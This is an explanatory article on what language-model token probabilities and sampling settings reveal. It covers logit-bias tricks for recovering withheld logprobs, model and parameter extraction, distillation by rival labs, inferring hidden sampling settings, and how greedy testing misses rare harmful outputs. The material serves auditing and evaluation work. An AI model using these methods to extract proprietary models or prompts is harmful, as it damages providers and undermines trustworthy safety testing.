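# What token probabilities and sampling settings reveal or hide about a language model

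## What a language model computes and what outsiders can see of it

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools work by repeating this operation. Most companies that train the largest models keep them on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. The model computes a long list of probabilities for each word it produces, but some APIs return only a few of them and others return none. How much an outsider can learn about a model, its hidden instructions or its origin depends largely on which probabilities the API returns and how well repeated queries can make up for the missing ones.

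### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers choose before training. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says that a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and that a token covers about four bytes of text. Among the models listed in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 has the smallest vocabulary, with 32,000 tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss has the largest, with 201,088. Vocabulary size hardly changes with model size within a family (the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 share one vocabulary), so outsiders can infer little from it about how large a model is.

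Given the tokens so far, the model's neural network computes an internal vector, and its last layer turns that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They are raw scores, and any of them may be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

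Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five tokens, A to E, and at some point in a text gives them the logits 4, 3, 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these logits add up to about 83.4, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's probability.

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.60 | 0.654 | −0.424 |
| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.241 | −1.424 |
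| C | 2 | 7.39 | 0.089 | −2.424 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.012 | −4.424 |
| E | −1 | 0.37 | 0.004 | −5.424 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, or logprob, which is how most interfaces report probabilities. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and each decrease of 1 in the logprob divides the probability by about 2.7.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the constant is c, the numerator becomes exp(zᵢ + c) = exp(c) × exp(zᵢ), every term of the sum in the denominator is also multiplied by exp(c), and the two factors cancel. Logits of 104, 103, 102, 100 and 99 would therefore give exactly the table's probabilities. Because of this property, called shift invariance, probabilities reveal the differences between logits but not their common level. In the table, each logprob is the logit minus 4.424, the logarithm of 83.4. To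 compare outputs without knowing the constant, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, subtract the average logprob from every logprob. For the five tokens, this gives 2.4, 1.4, 0.4, −1.6 and −2.6, whatever the original level was.

### From one token to a whole text

The model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure, the sampler, uses them to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here A. Plain random sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities, so B comes up about one time in four. Settings such as temperature and truncation change the distribution before the draw. The system then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the result. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes how this repeats until the sampler picks a special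 end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a set limit.

Because every token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole text y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If the sampler picks B and the model then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the two-token text "B." has a probability of 0.241 × 0.5, or about 0.12. Adding the logprobs (−1.424 and −0.693) and taking the exponential of the sum gives the same figure. Programs usually use this method because the product of hundreds of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

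*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports the probability that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 would continue a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with the novel's exact words when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gave 0.1431, or about one attempt in seven. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, so a single greedy answer would have missed the exact one. The calculation did not require generating any text, because someone with access to the model can get the probability of every token in the passage from one pass over it.

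Even a one-word answer hides how strongly the model favoured it over the alternatives. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" as technology, politics, sports or art. It answers "Art", and the logprobs show that this token had a probability of 97.23%, while "Sports" came second with 1.39%. These probabilities measure how strongly the model favours an answer, but OpenAI warns in the same guide that a model can favour a wrong answer just as strongly.

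Someone who sees only text can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each token appears. In a hundred draws from the five-token distribution, A would appear about 65 times, B 24, C nine and D once. E would probably not appear, in which case the observer could not tell it from a token with a probability of zero.

### Levels of access

The table below orders interfaces by how much of this they expose, from most to least. In every row, the sampler has picked B. Where an interface returns the logprobs of the K most likely tokens, K is 2.

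| Level of access | What the observer gets in the five-token example |
|---|---|
| Open weights | The model's parameters, and from them the logits for any prompt |
| Full logits | 4, 3, 2, 0 and −1 |
| Top-K logprobs with logit bias | A −0.424 and B −1.424 at once; C, D and E through further queries |
| Top-K logprobs | A −0.424 and B −1.424; for C, D and E only their joint share, 0.105 |
| Logprob of the chosen token | B, −1.424 |
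| Text only | B |
| Text with the reasoning hidden | B, without the tokens that the model generated on the way to it |

Logit bias explains the difference between the third row and the fourth. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, defines it as a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Customers can use it to ban a word or to force one. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes token probabilities as read access to the distribution and logit bias as write access. An observer with both can learn far more than with either alone. Suppose an observer adds 10 to the logit of E, raising it from −1 to 9. The interface now returns E and A as the top two tokens, with E's logprob 5 above A's. Without the added 10, E would be 5 below A.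 An unbiased query has already shown that A's logprob is −0.424, so E's must be −5.424. The observer has recovered a number that the interface was meant to withhold, and can do the same for every token in the vocabulary.

The rows are only roughly in order, because an interface that returns no logprobs but accepts a logit bias can reveal more than one that returns the top few. The method in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) uses greedy decoding and searches for the smallest bias that makes a given token the answer. For E, that bias is just over 5, the gap between its logprob and A's. An observer can also learn more by sampling repeatedly. If the interface reports the logprob of the chosen token, E's exact value appears the first time E is sampled, which takes about 227 draws on average. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues,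 2026) places most commercial interfaces at this level and bases its method on such repeated draws.

The bottom row covers models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI counts these reasoning tokens separately from visible output tokens. If the provider hides them, an observer no longer knows the full text on which the answer's probabilities depended. Asking again does not solve this, because each run may reason differently. The answer frequencies then estimate an average over all the hidden reasoning, Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r), where r is one possible chain of reasoning and y is the answer. They do not estimate a single distribution like the one in the five-token table.

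Writers on auditing usually use a coarser scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access opens the whole system, including its weights. Sampling probabilities count as grey-box, so all the rows of the table between the first and the last two are grey-box access.

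### Who is looking, and for what

A customer who pays for a particular model may want evidence that the provider is really serving it and has not quietly changed it. A developer may want similar evidence about a rival's service if it suspects the rival is running a copy of its model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) addresses the developer's case and includes a test that works when only the model's text output is available. The test gives the suspect model the openings of passages from the developer's training data, up to 16 times each, and counts how often it produces the true next token. These counts give only a crude estimate of each probability, but a roughly correct ranking of the passages is enough for the test. On the open model OLMo-7B, the estimated ranking closely followed the real one.

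Auditors want to know what a model is able and inclined to do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that logprobs give them more accurate estimates than sampling, because they can see how likely a behaviour is without waiting for the model to produce it.

A competitor mostly wants the model's abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they work out to an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account.

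An attacker may want the prompt. Many products consist of a general model plus hidden instructions that a business places before the user's message, and those instructions influence the probability of every token that follows. An attacker may instead want the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and facts about its design such as the hidden dimension, which is the length of the internal vector that feeds the last layer. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extracting a model. A thief wants the value of an expensive model without paying to train it, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to study for weaknesses that the original shares.

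A public interface gives customers and competitors the same logprobs, so the values that help a customer check a model also help a competitor measure it. Finlayson and colleagues favor disclosure, and prefer to regard what logits reveal as a feature that lets outsiders hold providers to account. The alternative is to vet evaluators before they connect and give them deeper access than the public gets.

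### Copying abilities and copying outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic notes that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The technique becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to someone else. The student can train on the teacher's text or on its full probability distributions. If the teacher's answer is the single token B, training raises the student's probability for B by reducing the loss −log q(B), where q is the student's distribution. If the teacher provides all five probabilities, the loss is −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, and one example teaches the student how the teacher ranks every alternative. Averaged over many sampled answers, the first loss equals the second, so the student can learn the same distribution from text, but it needs more examples because the samples are noisy.

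Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copied model's task accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the original's answer. They studied classifiers, but predicting a token is also classification, with the vocabulary as the labels, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applies both goals to language models. The goals conflict wherever the original is wrong. If the correct token in the example is B, a copy meant to be accurate should prefer B, while one meant to be faithful should still prefer A. With random sampling, a faithful copy must also match the original's probabilities, not just its most likely token. A copy with logits of 10, 3, 2, 0 and −1 makes the same greedy choice as the original, but when sampled it picks A more than 99% of the time, while the original picks A 65%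 of the time.

A copy has complete fidelity if it gives the same output as the original for every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence. Recovering the original's exact parameters is a still stronger goal, and queries alone cannot achieve it, because different parameters can produce identical outputs. Because of shift invariance, for example, changing the last layer so that it adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even high fidelity is hard to achieve by training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copyist had all of the original's training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time because of randomness in the training of both models. That is good enough for a competitor, who has no use for the original's mistakes. An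 attacker on reconnaissance wants to reproduce those mistakes, because the closer the copy is, the more likely it is that an input which fools the copy will also fool the original.

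## How sampling settings shape the text, and how they can be recovered from it

Two services can run the same model and return noticeably different text if they use different settings for the sampler, which picks each token using the model's probabilities. These settings determine how often unlikely tokens appear and whether some can appear at all. Many interfaces let customers choose the settings. In other products, the provider fixes them and keeps them private, but an outsider can often work them out by asking the same question many times.

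### The common settings

Greedy decoding always picks A in the five-token example. The other common settings reshape the distribution and then draw a token from it at random.

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here qᵢ is the probability that the sampler picks token i, and pᵢ is the model's own probability for that token. At T = 1 the two are equal. At T = 0.5 every gap between logits doubles. The gap between A and E grows from 5 to 10, so A becomes about 22,000 times as likely as E instead of 148 times. At T = 2 the gaps halve and the distribution flattens. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so serving software normally treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding.

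Truncation sampling keeps a set V of tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ / S for tokens in V, where S = Σⱼ pⱼ over V

The truncation methods differ only in how they choose V:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops as soon as the running total reaches p.
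- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction m of the top token's, so pᵢ ≥ m × p_max.

With p = 0.9, top-p keeps A, B and C, because A and B add up to only 0.895 and C brings the total to 0.984. With m = 0.1, the min-p threshold is a tenth of A's probability of 0.654, or 0.065, so min-p keeps C (0.089) and drops D (0.012).

| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
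| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.654 | 0.241 | 0.089 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.456 | 0.277 | 0.168 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p and min-p agree here but not in general. If a model considered 100 tokens equally likely, min-p would keep all of them, top-p with p = 0.9 would keep 90 and drop ten equally likely ones, and top-k with k = 2 would keep two. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives an example where top-p keeps more tokens than min-p. For the next word in a sentence describing a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%.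 A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4% and spreads the rest over many poor candidates. Top-p still allows words such as "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

### The order of operations

When a sampler combines temperature with truncation, the result can depend on which comes first. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9, applying temperature first gives tokens A and B a combined probability of 0.984, so top-p drops token C. Applying truncation first keeps C, which then appears in 1.6% of draws.

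Min-p keeps a token if its logit is within ln(1/m) of the top one, because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. For m = 0.1, the largest allowed gap is 2.3. Applying a temperature T first widens it to T × ln(1/m), or 4.6 at T = 2, so min-p also keeps D, whose logit is 4 below A's. Top-k is the exception, because temperature never changes the ranking of tokens and the k most likely ones stay the same.

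An interface can report logprobs from the model's original distribution or from the one the sampler has reshaped. At a temperature of 0.5, A's logprob would be −0.424 in the first case and −0.143 in the second. A truncated token would have no finite logprob in the second case. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) treats the values from OpenAI's GPT-3 interface as coming from the model's original distribution. Other interfaces may differ, but a customer who can set the temperature can check by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and seeing whether the logprobs change.

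A sampling setting may also have no effect. When Naseh and colleagues set both temperature and top-p on the GPT-3 interface, they found that only the temperature was applied.

### Why developers adopted truncation

Top-k came into use with a 2018 paper on story generation by Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, and top-p with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman and colleagues (2019). *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, by Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), summarises the problems these methods addressed. Greedy decoding gives only one answer to each prompt, and the text tends to be repetitive and poor. Sampling from the full distribution produces erratic text with many errors.

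The errors come from the tail of the distribution. Each token there is unlikely, but there are many of them and the sampler draws again at every step. D and E together have a probability of 1.6%, but if every step of a 100-token text had this distribution, the text would contain at least one D or E about 81% of the time. A single bad token can make the rest of the text worse, because the model predicts later tokens from text that includes it.

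Top-k removes the tail but uses the same k everywhere. A k large enough for an open-ended point in a story also allows nonsense where only one word fits, and lowering it excludes good options at the open-ended point. Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is more spread out. At high temperatures it keeps too many, because the flattened tail then makes up much of the total probability. Min-p was meant to fix this.

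### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The machine-learning conference ICLR chose their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined that paper's evidence and rejected the general claim.

The original benchmark results do show that min-p holds up better as the temperature rises. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Mistral 7B scored as follows:

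| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% |

However, top-p at the lowest temperature has the best score in the table, though its lead there is within the margin of error. On the paper's other main benchmark, the graduate-level science test GPQA, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3, against 0.5% for top-p. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would earn 25%. The result shows that min-p kept the model's answers readable, but it is little evidence that they were well reasoned.

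Schaeffer and colleagues reran GSM8K with models from four families, at 31 temperatures and with six values for each truncation setting. They compared the best score each sampler reached when given the same number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After the original team pointed out that the prompts were in the wrong format for most of the models, a second run gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead on two of 12 models.

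The two sides also disagree about the human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people score stories for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper had left out the third of the scores that were for plain sampling without truncation. The original analysis had also pooled all conditions into one test, including some with a top-p of 0.1, which removes most variety. In 12 separate tests on the remaining conditions, min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after correction for the number of tests. At a temperature of 1, the average quality scores in these conditions were 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for top-p.

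Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study, which they say reinforced their findings. It used different stories, participants and scoring instructions, and it applied temperature before truncation rather than after, so the two studies did not test quite the same samplers. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted the new data differently. Min-p scored best in some conditions, but it scored lower in those conditions than it did at gentler settings.

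Much of the disagreement is about what makes a fair comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, because users commonly pick a temperature and stay with it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler at its best settings, and accept that there is weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures. Someone who needs a high temperature therefore has some reason to use min-p, but the evidence does not show that it produces better text than a well-tuned alternative when the user is free to choose every setting.

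### Why greedy output can still vary

Even at a temperature of 0, where there is no random draw, the same prompt often produces different text because the logits vary slightly from one run to the next.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing each logit takes a huge number of additions, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models do not always perform them in the same order.

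Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a customer's logits depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Servers group requests from different customers into batches, which vary in size with how busy the server is. The software chooses an order of additions that is efficient for the batch size, and a different order can slightly change the result. In one test, the result for a single row of a matrix multiplication changed when the GPU computed it together with 2,047 other rows instead of alone. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time, which is evidence against a common explanation, that the variation comes mostly from random timing among the thousands of operations a GPU runs in parallel.

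These differences affect greedy decoding only when the two highest logits are almost equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a change in the last digits can then swap the top two tokens. In the five-token example, A leads B by a full point, so greedy decoding would choose A every time. But a long text contains many near-ties, and after one swap the model continues from a different text.

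Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Later work confirms that batching can change the text, though irregularly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed at token 58 in a batch of eight, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as the prompt on its own. Because the test used a single prompt, it doesn't show how often such changes happen. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also lists the type and number of GPUs as causes, and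 *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds the number format in which the model runs. The problem is worst for models that reason at length before answering. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in their early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

Fixing the random seed, the starting value for the sampler's random numbers, does not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the draw, not the arithmetic that produces the logits. The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. The change slowed the software. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards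 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that builds on this work.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which studies this variation in token probabilities instead of finished text, raises the possibility that an attacker could use it to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

Random sampling is much less sensitive to these differences than greedy decoding. If A's logit rose by 0.01, its probability would rise from 0.654 to 0.657, and an observer would need to count a very large number of answers to notice.

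### Estimating probabilities from repeated draws

Counting answers gives only an estimate of a token's probability, and its precision depends on the number of draws, n. If the draws are independent, the standard error of this estimate, which is the typical size of its error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For B, with a probability of 0.241, 100 draws give a standard error of 0.043. Rearranging the formula gives the number of draws needed for a chosen standard error s:

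n = p(1 − p) / s²

Estimating B's probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,830 draws. No token needs more than 2,500 for that precision, because p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, is never larger than 0.25. Each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the number of draws by 100, so a standard error of 0.001 for B takes about 183,000.

For rare tokens, an absolute error is not very informative. An estimate of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.01 says almost nothing about E. What matters is the error as a share of the probability, which is also roughly the error in the logprob. The number of draws needed to bring that share down to r is

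n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

For r = 0.1, this comes to about 53 draws for A, 315 for B and 22,600 for E. A token with a probability of one in a million would need about 100 million draws, so sampling is a poor way to measure rare behaviours. An interface that reports the logprob of the chosen token requires far fewer draws, because the token has to appear only once.

The observer can also put an upper limit on the probability of a token that never appears. A token with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n draws, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 draws without the token, the observer can be fairly confident that its probability is below 0.3%. The observer needs 678 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing E at least once.

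### Undoing the sampler

These estimates describe the sampler's distribution, q, and the observer may want the model's own, p. If the only setting in use is a known temperature, the conversion is simple. Dividing logits by T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so raising the result to the power T reverses it:

pᵢ = qᵢᵀ / Σⱼ qⱼᵀ

At T = 0.5, this means taking square roots. The square roots of the five values in the table's temperature 0.5 row are about 0.931, 0.342, 0.126, 0.017 and 0.006. Dividing each by their sum, 1.423, gives back 0.654, 0.241, 0.089, 0.012 and 0.004.

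The formula is exact, but the observer can only estimate q, and rare tokens' probabilities are much harder to estimate at a low temperature. E appears about once in 25,000 draws at T = 0.5, once in 227 at T = 1, and once in 27 at T = 2. An observer who can choose the temperature may therefore get better estimates by raising it and correcting for it afterwards. Measuring the gap between the logprobs of E and A to within 0.1 takes about 22,800 draws at T = 1 but 11,600 at T = 2, even though the correction at T = 2 doubles the error in the measured gap.

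Truncation removes information that no number of draws can recover. With k = 2, the observer sees A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. Any model in which A's logit is one point above B's, and both are above all the others, would give the same frequencies, whether C is a close third or practically impossible. The observer learns the ratio of A's probability to B's but not the original probabilities, because the rescaling depends on how much probability the removed tokens had.

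Knowing the sampling setting narrows the range of possible original probabilities. Suppose the observer sees A, B and C at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and knows that the sampler uses a top-p of 0.9. The original probabilities of the three tokens must have added up to at least 0.9. Those of A and B alone must have added up to less than 0.9, or top-p would have stopped at B. These conditions put A's original probability between 0.599 and 0.658, and the true value is 0.654. The observer learns only that D and E were no more likely than C and that all the missing tokens together had a probability of at most 0.1. If the interface accepts a logit bias, the observer can get around this limit by raising a dropped token's probability enough for top-p to keep it.

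### Recovering unknown settings

In 2023, two teams independently showed that outsiders could infer a system's sampling settings. Naseh and colleagues were concerned with commercial theft, since companies pay for human ratings to find the settings that suit their product. They estimated that comparing nine configurations, with 20 people rating 100 paragraphs from each, would cost $63,000. Ippolito and colleagues focused more on detecting machine-written text, which is easier when the detector's developers know how the text was sampled.

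Naseh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's probabilities for at least the top two tokens, either because the interface reports them or because the product runs on a known base model. The attacker then estimates the sampler's distribution by repeated draws and compares the two:

T = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) / ln(qᵢ / qⱼ)

In the five-token example, the logarithm of the ratio between A and B is 1 in the model's distribution. If the observed frequencies are 0.867 and 0.117, the logarithm of their ratio is 2, so the temperature is 0.5. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.008. The formula also works if the sampler truncates after applying the temperature, because the rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and so doesn't change their ratio.

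Once the attacker knows the temperature, they apply it to the model's probabilities and compare them with the frequencies again. If top-p is in use, pᵢ / qᵢ gives S, the total probability of the kept tokens, which Naseh and colleagues use as their estimate of the top-p setting. In the five-token example, this estimate would be 0.984 when the true setting is 0.9, because adding C takes the total well past the limit. In a real vocabulary, the last token kept is often much less likely, so the error is smaller. Ippolito and colleagues instead estimate a range. The setting must be above the total without the last kept token and no higher than the total with it, so in this example it is above 0.895 and at most 0.984. Prompts with different distributions give different ranges, and the true setting must lie in all of them.

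To find k, both teams count how many different tokens appear. Under top-k sampling, the count levels off at k for every prompt. Under top-p, the count varies with the prompt, and Ippolito and colleagues use this difference to tell the two methods apart. For example, a prompt asking for a random adverb has a very different number of plausible answers from one asking for a month. If the counts for these prompts still differ after many draws, the sampler is not using top-k.

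The number of draws needed depends heavily on the prompt. If k tokens are equally likely, about 2k ln k draws are enough to see all of them with high probability, which is about 300 for k = 40 and 920 for k = 100. Naseh and colleagues used 1,000 and 8,000 draws for the same values, and 20,000 for k = 100 combined with a temperature of 0.8, because the least likely tokens took so long to appear. Ippolito and colleagues looked for prompts that produced flatter distributions. These were hard to find because models continue accidental patterns. For example, after a list of random digits that happened to end in 2, 4 and 6, the model gave 8 a much higher probability than the other digits.

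| | Naseh and colleagues | Ippolito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer needs | Model's probabilities for the top two tokens, plus repeated draws | Repeated draws; for top-p, also a similar model as a reference |
| Models tested | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo | GPT-2, GPT-3, BLOOM, Pythia, ChatGPT |
| Temperature | Usually within 0.01 on GPT-2, with 10,000 draws | Not estimated |
| Top-k | 700 to 20,000 draws for k from 30 to 100 | Average error 0.9 to 2.3 for k up to 500, with up to 3,200 draws from each of two prompts |
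| Top-p | Usually within 0.005 on GPT-2 | Within 0.05 in 93% of cases at best and 7% at worst |

The wide range in the last cell comes from the choice of reference model. Without access to the real probabilities, Ippolito and colleagues had to assume that the target behaved like a model they could measure. With GPT-2 as the reference for GPT-2, 93% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, compared with only 7% when GPT-3 was the reference for the larger version of GPT-2. For top-p, knowing which model is behind the interface matters more than collecting extra samples.

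The attacks were cheap. Naseh and colleagues calculated that the hardest case, with temperature, top-k and top-p all in use, would take about 400,000 queries of five tokens each, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 at the time, depending on the version of GPT-3. In a trial with 100 randomly configured systems, their method identified the combination of settings every time. However, the team had set up all 100 systems itself, so the trial did not test the method on other companies' products.

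Ippolito and colleagues tested a live service, ChatGPT, by repeatedly asking it to roll a 20-sided die. In 115 samples, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. A fair die rolled 115 times would show every face about 95% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Four prompts gave top-p estimates of 0.74, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.86, which average 0.81. OpenAI did not disclose the real value, so the researchers could not check this estimate. The numbers may be missing because the model gave them very low probability, not because top-p sampling removed them, and the output would look the same. The samples also came from two releases of ChatGPT, and the settings could have changed between them.

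Other features of a service can mislead the observer. If a provider stores answers and reuses them for repeated prompts, random sampling looks like greedy decoding. Numerical variation can make greedy decoding look like random sampling. Naseh and colleagues first check whether a repeated prompt always gives the same text, and conclude that the system samples at random if it does not. This test would have given the wrong result for the Feynman prompt at a temperature of 0. Short answers make this error less likely, since all 1,000 of those runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with, because the observed frequencies then average over many distributions and the temperature formula applies to only one at a time.

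A provider can also deliberately make its sampling settings harder to recover. Naseh and colleagues proposed replacing about 10% of tokens with other likely ones. This made a temperature of 0.7 look like 0.79, and one of 0.9 look like 1.07. It also made the text slightly less fluent, as measured by how predictable it was to a language model. Some watermarks, which alter the sampler to mark its text, could distort token frequencies similarly.

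## Rare behaviours and memorised text that a single answer does not show

A model may comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 answers, or reproduce a private email once in six, so a tester who asks only once will probably see neither. A tester who asks many times is more likely to see them. Token probabilities can sometimes show how likely such outputs are without any sampling.

### The arithmetic of rare outputs

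If each answer shows some behaviour with probability p, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of n answers shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of answers | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |

If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 answers, a tester who collects 100 answers will almost certainly miss it, but a service that gives a million similar answers a day will produce it about 100 times. When none of n answers shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 100 answers without it are compatible with a rate as high as 3%. It takes about 30,000 such answers to rule out rates above one in 10,000.

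Testing at a low temperature makes rare outputs even harder to find. In the five-token example, the model gives E a probability of 0.44%. At a temperature of 1, a tester who draws 1,000 answers has a 98.8% chance of seeing E at least once. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to 3.9%, and with greedy decoding it is zero. If E were the first word of a harmful answer, a tester using greedy decoding would call the model safe, while customers using a temperature of 1 would get that answer about once in 227 attempts. An interface that reports the model's original logprobs would show −5.424 for E at any temperature, if it returned enough tokens to include E.

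### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a model while preserving its other abilities. Researchers have usually tested the result with greedy decoding, which produces only one answer to each question.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled many answers instead of relying on one. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The information seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but some sampled answers still contained the right keywords. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The model may have leaked in fewer than 10% of its answers to those questions, because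 an upper limit is higher than the measured rate, especially when the sample is small.

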